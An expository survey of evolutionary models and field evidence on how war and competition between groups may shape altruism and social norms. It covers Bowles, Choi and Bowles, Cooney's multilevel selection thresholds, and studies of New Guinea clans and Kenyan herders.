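The burial sites may not be typical. Many mobile foragers don't bury their dead, so cemeteries overrepresent other ways of life. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish a skeleton with an arrowhead in it, and they can't always tell a death in war from a murder within the group. Other biases lower the count. Fewer than a third of the arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated during the Indian Wars reached bone, and most skeletons are incomplete. In one Californian museum collection, more than 90% of the bones are missing. Bowles lists these problems himself, and there is no good way to tell which outweigh the others.

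Nine of Bowles's 15 archaeological entries also date from after the period he asks about, which ended about 7,000 years ago, and four of the 15 come from California. The six older entries vary so much (0%, 3%, 4%, 21%, 22% and 46%) that their average means little. Living foragers are also an uncertain guide. The !Kung of southern Africa may be peaceful because states stopped their wars, and contact with outsiders may have changed other peoples in the sample. Researchers still disagree about whether war is ancient or arose late in human history. The evidence supports Bowles's own cautious conclusion, that fighting may have been deadly enough for many groups over long periods, better than it supports any single rate for all of prehistory.

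### Hostility and altruism together

Bowles's formulas take war as given. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles let the amount of war depend on the people in the groups. Each person in their simulation inherits two traits. One makes the person either altruistic, meaning willing to bear costs for the group, or selfish. The other makes the person either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic, whom Choi and Bowles call parochial altruists, fight. Selfish parochials are hostile to outsiders but won't risk their lives for the group.

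The simulation has 20 groups of 26 people, all of them tolerant and selfish at the start. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, set out what happens in each generation:

- Each group meets another. The meeting is peaceful with a probability equal to the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members, and hostile otherwise.
- A hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore don't fight.
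- The side with more parochial altruists wins with a probability of ½ plus half of that difference. If it doesn't win, the war is a draw.
- Each fighter on either side dies with a probability of 0.14. If one side wins, everyone left in the losing group then dies with a probability of 2.5 times the difference.
- Children of randomly chosen couples from the winning group take the places of the dead.
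- After a peaceful meeting, tolerant people benefit from each tolerant person in the other group, for instance through trade or help in bad years.
- Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to provide a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share. People then have children in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of each group moves elsewhere.

Suppose a group with 60% parochial altruists meets a group with 20%, and everyone else in both groups is tolerant. The tolerant shares are 0.4 and 0.8, so the probability of a hostile meeting is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The shares of parochial altruists differ by 0.4, so the probability of war is 0.68 × 0.4 ≈ 0.27. The stronger group wins 70% of such wars.

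| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Peaceful meeting | 0.32 |
| Hostility without war | 0.41 |
| War that ends in a draw | 0.08 |
| Conquest by the stronger group | 0.19 |

In this example, a conquest kills the whole losing group, because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. The winners lose about two of their 16 or so fighters. If the tolerant members are all selfish, about 44% of the children who settle the conquered land are parochial altruists. This share is lower than the winning group's because children inherit the two traits separately. Even so, the share of parochial altruists across the two territories rises from 40% to about 50%. In a draw, fighters on both sides die and neither group gains anything.

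Choi and Bowles's simulated population spent most of its 50,000 generations in either a peaceful or a warlike condition. In the peaceful condition, most people were tolerant and selfish, 4% were parochial altruists, and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike one, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could stay in either condition for a long time, then switch in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. War killed 3.6% of people per generation in the warlike condition, less than a third of the rate Bowles had estimated for real foragers, so the result didn't require an implausibly high death rate.

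Wars were most common when parochial altruists made up between 40% and 70% of the population. Above 70%, groups were more evenly matched and fought less, although they remained hostile to each other.

Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders spreads alone. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices for benefits that their selfish neighbours share, and they win no land because they don't fight. Selfish parochials lose the gains from peaceful exchange and add nothing to the group's strength in war. People with both traits are hostile enough to start wars and altruistic enough to fight in them, which helps their group win. Each parochial altruist would still have more children by giving up either trait. They persist because groups go to war mainly when one side has more fighters than the other, so most of the parochial altruists in a war are on the stronger side, and the benefits of their sacrifice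 go largely to people like themselves.

Tolerant altruists, who help their own group and get along with others, are rare in both conditions. This is partly because Choi and Bowles fixed the size of every group, so altruists could make their group grow only through conquest. To isolate the effect of war, they left out the other route, in which a prosperous group sends out more emigrants. The result therefore doesn't show that altruism without hostility can never spread.

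Choi and Bowles also found fewer parochial altruists and fewer war deaths when groups were larger or more people moved between them. Parochial altruists became more common when victors killed more of the losing side's civilians, and more common still when the victors' fighters had children with the survivors. Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found genes for these traits, and that teaching and experience can easily redirect or override hostility to outsiders. They consider it essential to add cultural learning to the model before drawing conclusions about people today.

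### Starting wars and winning them

Parochial altruists in this simulation both cause wars and fight them. *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (Lehmann and Feldman, 2008) treats causing wars and fighting them as separate traits. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack another, and bravery makes it more likely to win once it has attacked. Both traits directly reduce his fitness, but victory brings the winners resources, such as land and mates, that help them have more children.

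Lehmann and Feldman found that selection could favour both belligerence and bravery even in large groups, where a man is only distantly related to most of those who benefit from his sacrifice. A group that conquers a territory fills it with its own descendants, so a brave man's relatives gain a great deal at once. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare*, a later study of who in a family gains from war, credits them with showing how kin selection could lead young men in large groups to fight even when it harms them. In *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, Lehmann compared his equations with Bowles's 2006 formula and found that they agreed in substance, although his describe help to kin and Bowles's describes competition between groups.

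Separating the traits makes it clearer that war can favour attackers as well as defenders. A group full of brave people who never attack would keep its own land but take none. Lehmann said in a news report, *Tribal war drove human evolution of aggression* (2008), that the study doesn't help us understand wars between states, for which economists and political scientists have their own theories.

### When the losers copy the winners

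In the models so far, fighting is advantageous because the winners gain land, resources or mates. Gil Henriques, Burton Simon and colleagues showed in 2019 that war can spread even when the winners gain none of these. Sturtz (2019), in *Imitation breeds war in new evolutionary theory*, describes their model, which has two kinds of people. Warriors fight but have few children, and shepherds have many children but can't defend themselves. Parents pass on to their children the likelihood of becoming one or the other. Groups can die out in a drought, split when they grow too large, or attack each other. A winning group either destroys the loser or imposes its own culture on it, which the modellers call acculturation.

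A group that wins a war passes on its belligerence and its tendency to impose its culture, along with other traits. Suppose that belligerent groups, which have more warriors, win 60% of their wars against peaceful groups, and that every loser adopts the winner's culture. Ten such wars convert six groups to belligerence and four to peace, a net gain of two belligerent groups. Belligerence spreads in this way even if all 20 groups end up with fewer people. Similarly, a gene that is passed to more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs can spread even if it makes the animal less healthy.

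The outcome depended on which traits could change and where the groups started. In some runs the groups fought each other to extinction, and in others they settled into peace. When all the traits could evolve, belligerence, the production of warriors and acculturation rose together, and groups more often converted the people they defeated instead of killing them. Simon warned that the causes of today's conflicts are far too complex for such a model.

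This is the most cultural of the war models, and the one in which a norm's success depends least on people's welfare. In Bowles's formula, a norm of conquest at least brings its holders more land and children. Here such a norm can spread while leaving everyone worse off, including the conquerors. The model doesn't require much killing, so low death rates in the archaeological record would not count against it. But it assumes that the defeated adopt the victors' eagerness for war along with their other customs. They might instead learn to avoid war, as Japan seems to have done after 1945.

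### What the simpler models leave out

Rusch (2014), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans*, reviews the theory of parochial altruism and warns that readers can misinterpret its best-known models in two ways. They may overlook that fighters can benefit directly from the victories they help to win, which would make their behaviour less altruistic than it looks. They may also miss that some assumptions about how and how often groups fight implicitly make the members of a group close relatives. For example, when the winners' children resettle a conquered territory, the new neighbours share parents and grandparents.

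Choi and Bowles anticipated the point about direct benefits. They acknowledge that surviving fighters share in the spoils, but report that the risk of death far outweighed this gain in their simulations. Relatedness is a bigger problem for applying the models elsewhere. Where victors tax the defeated instead of replacing them, kinship within groups doesn't build up in this way, so something else has to sustain altruism. Enforcement can do this, as among Turkana herders in Kenya, who punish men for cowardice on raids.

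Rusch also argues that simplifying assumptions limit what the models can explain. *The Two Sides of Warfare* (Rusch 2014) presents an extended model that distinguishes attack from defence, in which altruism evolved more readily for defence. Deterrence and risk avoidance could change the outcome considerably. In some runs, groups settled into a lasting tolerance of some theft by their neighbours. These results weaken the link between self-sacrifice and aggression, because people can be willing to die for their group without wanting to attack anyone.

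Many models also assume that the people who start a war share its risks. In *Leaders of war*, Sankey, Hunt and colleagues simulated 200 groups of 20 in which only the leader decides whether to fight. By default, leaders have twice their followers' chance of reproducing when the group wins a resource. People who put more effort into a fight are more likely to die in it, and leaders and followers can evolve different levels of effort. Depending on the conditions, the population evolved either "heroic" leaders, who do more than their share of the fighting, or "exploitative" leaders, who start wars and let their followers take the risks. Small groups, little migration and frequent encounters favoured exploitative leaders. Choi and Bowles found that parochial altruists were also most common when groups were small and migration was low, so the conditions that favour self-sacrifice among equals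 may also favour leaders who exploit it when one person decides whether to fight.

War may not require group selection. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* explains it entirely through individuals acting in their own interest, and its results fit broad patterns in ethnography and archaeology. In *Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favours polymorphism in belligerence and bravery*, Mullon and Lehmann (2022) modelled how helping, raiding, and bravery in attack and defence evolve together. They found that selection favoured a lasting mixture of people who differed in belligerence and bravery.

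The evidence that altruism and hostility go together in real people is mixed, according to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, which cites studies of small-scale and industrial societies. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether the models describe people's actual preferences. Over five studies with 1,121 participants, they developed measures to test the models' assumptions among groups in real conflicts. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two explanations of human cooperation that don't involve war, the need to work together to raise children and to find food.

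### What victory selects

In all the models, war favours traits that help a group win, including the courage to risk death for other members. If victory brings land or converts, war also favours the willingness to attack. It favours norms of sharing indirectly, because they reduce the disadvantage that brave or generous people face within their own group. The models differ on whether war favours mercy. Choi and Bowles found more parochial altruists when victors killed more civilians, while groups in the 2019 model came to spare the defeated and impose their culture on them. Sparing people helps a norm spread when the survivors adopt it, so their survival is little reason to expect that they will be free to live as they like.

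Tolerant people in the Choi and Bowles simulation gain from every peaceful meeting with outsiders, but they stop gaining once enough of their neighbours are hostile. War therefore removes the reward for tolerance even in groups that would prefer to stay tolerant.

Many other values have no effect on who wins, so *a* is zero for them in Bowles's formula. Examples may include a group's views on how to treat animals, mourn the dead or choose a spouse. If such a norm leads its followers to have fewer children, it declines, however admirable it is. If it doesn't, its fate depends on which group happens to hold it. Among 20 groups of equal strength that conquer and resettle each other's land at random, a custom found in only one group has a 1 in 20 chance of ending up everywhere. If that group also has the best fighters, the custom is much more likely to spread everywhere, and a historian could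 later easily mistake it for the cause of the group's victories.

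## How strong competition between groups must be

The war simulations show that competition between groups can sustain costly cooperation, but they cover only the costs, group sizes and rates of conflict that researchers tried. Mathematicians have since found a general formula for how strong the competition has to be in a simple model that Shishi Luo introduced in 2014 and Daniel Cooney and colleagues have extended.

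### An equation with two levels

The model describes a large number of groups, each with some share of cooperators and defectors. Defectors leave more successors than cooperators in the same group, and each successor replaces a random member of that group. Groups also copy themselves, more often if they do well, and each copy replaces a random group. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) points out that this copying can also represent one group adopting another's whole mix of behaviour.

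When there are infinitely many groups of infinite size, the process follows the two-level replicator equation:

∂*f*/∂*t* = ∂/∂*x* [*x*(1 − *x*) *π*(*x*) *f*] + *λ* *f* [*G*(*x*) − *Ḡ*]

- *x* is the share of cooperators in a group, and *f* is how common groups with that share are.
- *π*(*x*) is how much better a defector does than a cooperator in such a group.
- *G*(*x*) is the success of such a group, usually the average payoff of its members, and *Ḡ* is the average success of all groups.

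The left side is the rate at which groups with a given share of cooperators, *x*, become more common. The first term on the right is selection within groups, which lowers the share of cooperators in every mixed group. The term counts the groups whose share falls to *x* from above, minus those whose share falls from *x* to below it. The share falls slowly when nearly everyone in the group behaves alike, because *x*(1 − *x*) is then close to zero. The second term is competition between groups, in which groups that do better than average multiply and the rest decline.

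*λ* is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them. At *λ* = 1, a difference in payoff changes the relative numbers of two kinds of group as fast as it changes the relative numbers of cooperators and defectors inside a group. At *λ* = 0.1, the same difference changes the relative numbers of the two kinds of group a tenth as fast.

### The threshold

Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, proved that cooperation dies out if *λ* is below a certain value and persists if *λ* is above it. Their proof covers any smooth payoffs for which defectors always do better than cooperators in their own group, and all-cooperator groups do better than all-defector groups. The threshold is:

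*λ*\* = *θ* × *π*(1) / (*G*(1) − *G*(0))

Here *π*(1) is what a person gains by defecting when everyone else in the group cooperates, and *G*(1) − *G*(0) is the difference in success between a group of cooperators and a group of defectors. The exponent *θ* describes how rare nearly all-cooperator groups are at the start. For small *ε*, the share of groups with a fraction of defectors below *ε* is proportional to *ε*<sup>*θ*</sup>. If the groups are spread evenly over all possible mixes, 1% of them have fewer than 1% defectors, and *θ* is 1. If the share shrinks with the square of *ε*, so that only 0.01% of groups have fewer than 1% defectors, *θ* is 2 and the threshold doubles.

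The formula follows from a race between two rates:

- In a group of almost all cooperators, the defectors' share grows at the rate *π*(1). A group that still has few defectors after a long time must have started with extremely few.
- Such groups are rare, so the fraction of the original groups that remain cooperative falls at the rate *θπ*(1).
- Meanwhile, cooperative groups multiply at the rate *λG*(1), and all-defector groups at the rate *λG*(0).
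- Cooperation lasts if *λG*(1) − *θπ*(1) is greater than *λG*(0), which rearranges to *λ* > *λ*\*.

The formula doesn't include the temptation to defect in a group split evenly between cooperators and defectors, because groups pass through that mix fairly quickly and spend most of their time with nearly all cooperators or nearly all defectors.

In a donation game, a cooperator gives up *c* so that another member of the group gains *b*, and a defector gives nothing. Defecting always saves *c*, and a group of cooperators earns *b* − *c* more per person than a group of defectors, so the threshold *λ*\* is *θc*/(*b* − *c*). If *c* = 1 and the groups start evenly spread (*θ* = 1), the threshold is 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5 when *b* = 3 and 1/(1.5 − 1) = 2 when *b* = 1.5. Above the threshold, the population settles into a lasting mixture of groups in which the overall share of cooperators is 1 − *λ*\*/*λ*.

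| Strength of competition between groups (*λ*) | Cooperators in the long run, benefit 3 | Cooperators in the long run, benefit 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 0% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 80% |

The row for *λ* = 1 agrees with the earlier rule that cooperation spreads when *b* × *F*ST > *c*. An even spread of groups has an *F*ST of one third. With a benefit of 3, the two sides of the rule are equal, and the population does not change. With a benefit of 1.5, cooperation declines.

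When competition between groups is slow, the benefit must be much larger than the cost. If *λ* is 0.1 and the groups start evenly spread, it must be more than 11 times the cost. Norms within the group can lower this requirement. At *λ* = 1, the benefit must be more than twice the cost if people meet at random, but only 1.6 times if a quarter of their meetings are reserved for people who behave as they do. Without competition between groups, the same sorting would require a benefit of more than four times the cost.

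### How much depends on a few extreme groups

In the earlier example with two groups, cooperation eventually declined because selection used up the differences between them. In an infinite population, cooperation can last forever because some groups are always even closer to full cooperation, and their copies replace groups where cooperation has declined.

A real population would run out of such groups. If no group starts with more than, say, 95% cooperators, *θ* is infinite and no amount of competition can preserve cooperation. If some groups start with no defectors at all, *θ* is 0 and any competition is enough, because the equation leaves out migration and mutation, which could bring defectors in. The threshold therefore depends on a few extreme groups that would be hard to find and measure. Because real groups exchange members, they probably need stronger competition than the formula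 implies.

Cooney and colleagues also give a threshold for a finite number of groups, using a related model in which change within groups is much faster than change between them. For the donation game, cooperation is more likely than defection to take over when the relative strength of selection between groups exceeds

(*n* − 1)/(*m* − 2) × *c*/(*b* − *c*)

where *m* is the number of groups and *n* the number of people in each. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 0.25 for 102 groups of 51 people, 2.5 for 12 groups of 51, and 25 for 12 groups of 501. A few large societies are a much harder setting for this kind of selection than many small bands.

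### When a mixed group does best

Suppose that cooperating means standing guard. A village does best with some guards and some farmers, because thieves take the harvest if nobody stands guard, and nobody farms if everybody does. In this model, even strong competition between villages doesn't produce that mix. Cooney and Mori prove that, however strong the competition, the long-run average payoff can't exceed that of an all-cooperator group. Researchers call this limit the shadow of lower-level selection.

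In one of their examples, groups do best with 75% cooperators, but as competition becomes stronger the population gathers around 50%, where a group does exactly as well as one with only cooperators. The loss there is small. It can be much larger, as in a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 in which two cooperators who meet each waste 1.8 by duplicating the other's work:

| | Share of cooperators | Average payoff |
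|---|---|---|
| Best possible group | 56% | 0.56 |
| All-cooperator group | 100% | 0.20 |
| Population under unlimited competition | 11% | 0.20 |

Groups with the best mix of cooperators and defectors multiply fastest for a while. But defectors gain inside them, so the groups move past that mix and decline. The groups that later replace them descend from groups that began with more cooperators. The longer the process runs, the closer to full cooperation the surviving lines must have started. They have also spent more of their history near full cooperation, growing only as fast as an all-cooperator group can.

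Selection within groups limits what competition between groups can achieve only when groups can't maintain the best mix of behaviours. A village that assigns guard duty by rota and fines people who miss their turn has made the mix a norm, and nobody gains by deviating from it. Competition could then favour that village over the others, as Boyd and Richerson describe for stable norms.

A similar problem limits how demanding a norm can be. Cooney and colleagues analyse a game in which each person chooses an effort and receives a multiple of the partner's effort minus the square of their own. If the multiple is 10, a group does best when everyone makes an effort of 5, which gives each member a payoff of 25. Suppose that defectors make no effort and *θ* is 1. At *λ* = 1, a norm of 5 dies out, while a norm of 2.5 survives and yields an average payoff of 12.5. At *λ* = 4, a norm of 5 survives and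 yields an average of 18.75, but a norm of 4 yields 20.

Cooney and Mori also show that when groups of several types compete, the type with the highest long-run growth rate takes over. So at *λ* = 4, groups with the norm of 4 would replace groups with the norm of 5, if both types start with the same *θ*. The more demanding norm would be better for everyone if everyone kept it, but people also have more reason to break it, so weaker competition between groups favours less demanding norms.

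### Contests, neighbours and stable norms

In the basic equation, a group's growth depends on its own success and the average success of all groups. War is a contest between two particular groups. Alexiou and Cooney (2024), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, replace the growth rates with the probability that one group beats another. They prove that defectors take over when contests are rare enough. For the exact threshold they offer a conjecture, which their simulations support:

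*λ*\* = *θ* × *π*(1) / (probability that all-cooperators beat all-defectors − probability that they lose)

Here *λ* is the rate of contests relative to the strength of selection within groups. If defecting saves 1, the groups start evenly spread and cooperators win 90% of such contests, the threshold for *λ* is 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25. If they win 60%, it is 5. It can't fall below 1, because even a rich group can't win more than 100% of its contests. The shadow also seems to persist. In simulations of a game where 75% cooperators is best, the population again gathered near 50%.

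Alexiou and Cooney prove a very different result for cases where cooperators do better than defectors once enough of their group cooperates. Any competition between groups, however weak, then leads to full cooperation, provided that some groups start above that tipping point and more cooperative groups tend to win. They present this as a counterpart to Boyd and Richerson's result on selection among stable norms. The strength of competition therefore mainly affects how fast a well-enforced norm spreads, but it determines whether a norm survives at all if the norm leaves its followers worse off on balance.

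In a model of contests between groups with altruistic punishers, Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, found that as punishment is made stronger, the long-run average payoff can fall before it rises.

In all of these models, groups have no location and cooperation helps only the group that practises it. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) study a harder case, in which a cooperative group also makes a sacrifice that benefits its neighbours, as a village does when it keeps a shared river clean. They place 1,000 groups of about 100 people around a ring. Cooperation then puts a person at a disadvantage within the group and the group at a disadvantage among other groups, and it would disappear if groups interacted at random.

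Whether the location of groups helps cooperation survive depends on which groups replace which. If the most successful groups in the whole population split and replace a random neighbour, cooperation fails even when nothing selects against it inside groups. This is the cancellation effect again, since successful groups mostly replace other cooperative groups. Cooperation can last if a splitting group replaces its worst-performing neighbour, or if a group that dies out is replaced by its best-performing neighbour, but it still fails if selection within groups is too strong. The model is too different from Cooney's to test *λ*\* or the shadow, but it shows that a norm of helping other groups can survive competition if that competition is local.

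### Is group selection just kin selection?

Some biologists argue that all these results are kin selection in other words, and for simple payoffs one account does translate into the other. In the first worked example of two groups, the average cooperator lived in a group with 68% cooperators, and the average free rider in one with 32%. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness *r* in Hamilton's rule, which measures how much more likely cooperators are than others to share a group with cooperators. It is also the *F*ST of the two groups, so the condition *b* × *F*ST > *c* is the same as Hamilton's rule, *b* × *r* > *c*.

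Multilevel selection and kin selection define altruism differently. Suppose people meet in random pairs, and a helper gives up 1 unit to produce 3, which the pair divides equally. The helper ends up 0.5 better off than if he had done nothing, and his partner gains 1.5. Smith explains that this is altruism under multilevel selection, because the helper gains less than his partner, but not under kin selection, because the helper still gains. Both accounts predict that helping spreads. If the helper has to give up 2 units instead, he loses 0.5, and the act is altruistic under both definitions. Both accounts then predict that helping can spread only if helpers meet each other more often than by chance.

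Payoffs that depend on what others do, such as the value of one more guard, are harder to translate. Smith wrote in 2020 that opinions ranged from complete equivalence to equivalence only under very limited conditions. Defenders of equivalence use regression to calculate a cost and a benefit for any situation. Critics reply that these numbers have no natural meaning, because they change with the structure of the population, and that the method can misdescribe how the process works. They disagree about whether the formula explains the change, but a correct model of the same population gives the same change either way.

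The psychologist Steven Pinker argued against group selection in a 2012 essay, saying there was "no need to complicate the theory of natural selection" with another level. Joseph Henrich replied that group selection is one of three accounting systems. The others are individual fitness and inclusive fitness, which also counts a person's effects on relatives. He compared choosing among them to an engineer choosing coordinates for tracking a satellite. The engineer can get the right orbit by measuring the satellite's position from the centre of the earth or from a passing meteor, but using the meteor makes the calculation very hard.

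Henrich added that Pinker had skipped the case where selection within groups has reached equilibrium, which matters most for Boyd and Richerson's theory. He also warned against considering only one group at a time. An animal that has eaten its fill can let another member of its group have the remaining food or leave it to rot. If there is only one group, selection favours waste, because sharing leaves the animal worse off relative to the others, but with several groups selection will often favour sharing. A careful kin-selection calculation should give the same answer, so the example is a reason to include other groups in the model under either account.

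Pinker and Henrich also disagreed about facts. As Henrich reports it, Pinker explained much of human cooperation as a mismatch, in which instincts for trading favours in small groups also lead people to cooperate with strangers. If so, people in small communities should be at least as generous and as ready to punish unfairness in experiments as people in large societies. Henrich cites results from many societies that show more generosity and more punishment in larger societies where people buy and sell more. This is evidence against a simple mismatch, but it doesn't show that competition between groups caused the difference. People could have learned to be fair to strangers through markets or courts, without one society replacing another.

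## Field studies of competing groups

Every threshold in these models depends on how often groups replace each other and how much they differ. Anthropologists have tried to measure both through fieldwork, which is the only way to get those numbers.

### Clans that disappear in New Guinea

In *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson searched ethnographies of New Guinea, where small groups often fought, for groups that had ceased to exist. One of their strongest cases came from the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt, who estimated that 35% of men among the Mae Enga died from war. About 18% of Mae Enga clans disappeared every 25-year generation. Typically a clan lost a war with a neighbour, and most of its members scattered to other clans where they had relatives. Turchin's *the new guinea puzzle* gives rates elsewhere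 in New Guinea of 1.6% to 31.3% of groups per generation, with a median of 16.7%.

Soltis and colleagues inferred that a trait benefiting groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them, as Richerson, Baldini and colleagues report in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016). A simple calculation gives much the same answer if one group in fifty has the trait at first, groups with it never fail, and surviving groups fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers.

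| Groups without the trait that fail per generation | Time to reach half of all groups | Time to reach nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | 6,000 years | 9,400 years |
| 16.7% (median) | 530 years | 830 years |
| 31.3% (highest) | 260 years | 410 years |

Boyd and colleagues' extinction model used a failure rate of 1.5% a year, or about 31% per generation, which is at the top of the New Guinea range. At the median rate, the same spread takes twice as long, and even that is a best case. If the trait only halves a group's risk of failing, the times in the middle row grow to about 1,000 and 1,600 years. If clans fail for reasons unrelated to their norms, such as a bad harvest or a larger neighbour, the trait doesn't spread at all. The estimate is based on how often groups vanished, and nobody observed a norm spreading this way, so it is best read as an upper limit on how fast one could.

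Richerson and colleagues consider this pace consistent with the gradual growth of societies over the past 10,000 years. It is much too slow to explain a norm that takes over a country within a century. Such a norm has to spread by imitation, migration or deliberate reform.

Turchin, who studies how large states arise, accepts the figures but thinks they describe groups that are too small to matter. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, and so many could hardly have survived if whole peoples had often replaced each other. Enga clans mostly fought other Enga clans. Turchin attributes this to the mountains and dense forest, which keep wars local. On the open Eurasian steppe, speakers of Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic languages, and then Russians, spread across thousands of kilometres, and other languages died out. He concludes that, despite the killing, cultural group selection in New Guinea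 was very weak.

I think the objection is a strong one, and it reaches beyond New Guinea.

 

A high death rate in war is weak evidence of selection on norms if the two sides have nearly the same norms, as clans of one people usually do. The same caveat applies to Bowles's data on war deaths.

When the losers scatter, selection on culture need not weaken if the host clans teach their customs to the refugees. Bownds (2009) explains in *prosociality in large human groups more* that selection on culture can in that case be strong where group selection on genes is weakest.

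### How much neighbours differ

Bell and colleagues measured cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring nations. They took the cultural data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes, and the genetic data from a classic 1994 compilation of population genetics. Cultural *F*ST was roughly ten times as high as genetic *F*ST.

Cooperation spreads when *b* × *F*ST > *c*, so at an *F*ST of 0.005 the benefit has to be more than 200 times the cost. A day's unpaid work on an irrigation channel, for example, would have to be worth more than 200 days' work to the group. At 0.08, it would have to be worth more than 12.5 days. Discover's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* gives the ratios at the study's median values as 311.5 for genes and 14.15 for culture. These ratios use the benefit minus the cost, and correspond to an *F*ST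 of about 0.003 for genes and 0.066 for culture.

Few unpaid tasks bring benefits twelve times as large as the sacrifice they require, so even with the cultural figure, group selection would have difficulty favoring a norm that demands a large sacrifice. Where enforcement removes most of that sacrifice, a small difference between groups is enough for group selection to favor the norm.

Richerson and colleagues extended the measurements to political, religious, ethnic and regional groups, using surveys from Africa, the Arab world, Scotland, California and elsewhere. The values were consistently above 0.01 and exceeded 0.6 for some traits. Some of these estimates rest on one or two survey questions. Survey answers are also less definite than genes, because people may understand a translated question differently or describe a norm they don't follow. Bell and colleagues nevertheless believed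 they had underestimated cultural variation, according to Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*.

Genetic differences between groups may be even smaller than the older figures suggest. Among 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest genetic *F*ST that geneticists found was 0.002. Critics have also called Bowles's much higher estimate for foragers, a median of 0.076, inflated. If the Congolese figure held for prehistoric foragers, the greatest sacrifice that could spread through war under his formula would be about forty times smaller. The Congolese groups are not foragers, so the comparison only shows how sensitive his formula is to the estimate.

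### Four herding peoples in Kenya

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew looked for signs that selection between groups has shaped people's norms. They imagined two norms about stealing livestock, one that forbids stealing from anybody who follows the same norm and one that forbids stealing only from relatives. People who follow the second norm keep robbing each other, so over time they should lose land, members and imitators to people who follow the first. If this kind of competition has shaped norms, cooperation should extend about as far as shared norms do.

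The Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana herd cattle, camels, sheep and goats on neighbouring stretches of dry savanna in northern Kenya. They move with the seasons and compete for pasture and water. Sometimes they agree to share, and sometimes they raid each other's herds and drive each other off the best land.

Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, covering cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life, and customs that mark group membership. Almost all participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing animals. The stranger came from the main character's own clan, another clan of the same ethnic group, or another ethnic group. Each participant heard only one of these versions and said whether the main character had acted rightly.

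The differences in norms were small within each people and much larger between peoples. The last column applies the simple rule for costly cooperation.

| Groups compared | Cultural *F*ST | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clans or territorial sections of one people | 0.002 to 0.058 | 500 to 17 |
| Different peoples | 0.087 to 0.215 | 11.5 to 4.7 |

Support for helping strangers followed the same pattern. When the *F*ST between the two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, a participant's predicted probability of endorsing cooperation fell by nearly half. Participants most often approved of sharing relief food with a hungry woman and helping an injured man get to hospital, even across group lines, and least often approved of trusting a stranger to sell a cow and bring back the money.

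When Handley and Mathew calculated *F*ST separately for each kind of norm, only raiding norms and markers of membership had a significant effect. The effect of raiding norms was about three times as large. This fits a theory in which groups win or lose land and herds by fighting. But Handley and Mathew acknowledge that they could not have predicted this result, because they didn't know beforehand which norms affect a group's success.

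Distance is an obvious alternative explanation, because people who live far apart have fewer dealings with each other. Across these groups, the correlation between distance and *F*ST was 0.93, which makes the two very hard to separate. In a model that included both, *F*ST had a strong effect and distance had no significant effect. Differences in raiding norms, the best predictor of cooperation, were also less correlated with distance (0.63). Handley and Mathew suggest that distance makes norms diverge, and that competition between the resulting groups then shapes whom people help.

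The evidence for that last step is weaker than the sample size suggests. The stories about another people usually didn't name it, so the analysis used the same *F*ST for everyone who heard them, an average over all six pairs of peoples. Most of the result therefore comes from comparing strangers of one's own people with strangers from outside. Favouritism towards one's own people, whatever its origin, would produce such a contrast. The study doesn't show, for example, whether the Turkana would be more willing to help the neighbours whose norms are closest to their own.

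A separate test of one pair of peoples went against the prediction. Rendille participants were more willing to endorse cooperation with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they shared more norms with the other clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on the friendship of the larger and stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew think elders may have worked out these norms by deliberation.

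The Borana were another exception, with the highest rates of cooperation overall and especially towards other peoples. The Borana in the sample are strongly influenced by Islam, which encourages giving more generally. Handley and Mathew suggest that selection may also act on religious groups that include several peoples. That is possible, but the explanation is difficult to refute if researchers can invoke a larger group whenever cooperation crosses a boundary. Testing it would require comparing Muslim and non-Muslim communities within one people.

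### Competition without war

Lobster fishermen in Maine who work from the same harbour form a gang, claim a stretch of sea and may cut the traps of outsiders who fish there. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* treats these gangs as cultural groups whose practices can spread or disappear. A gang can lose territory to its neighbours even if all its members survive and keep fishing, and it can copy a practice that works in the next harbour. However, Maine also regulates lobstering, so a practice found in every harbour may have come from state law.

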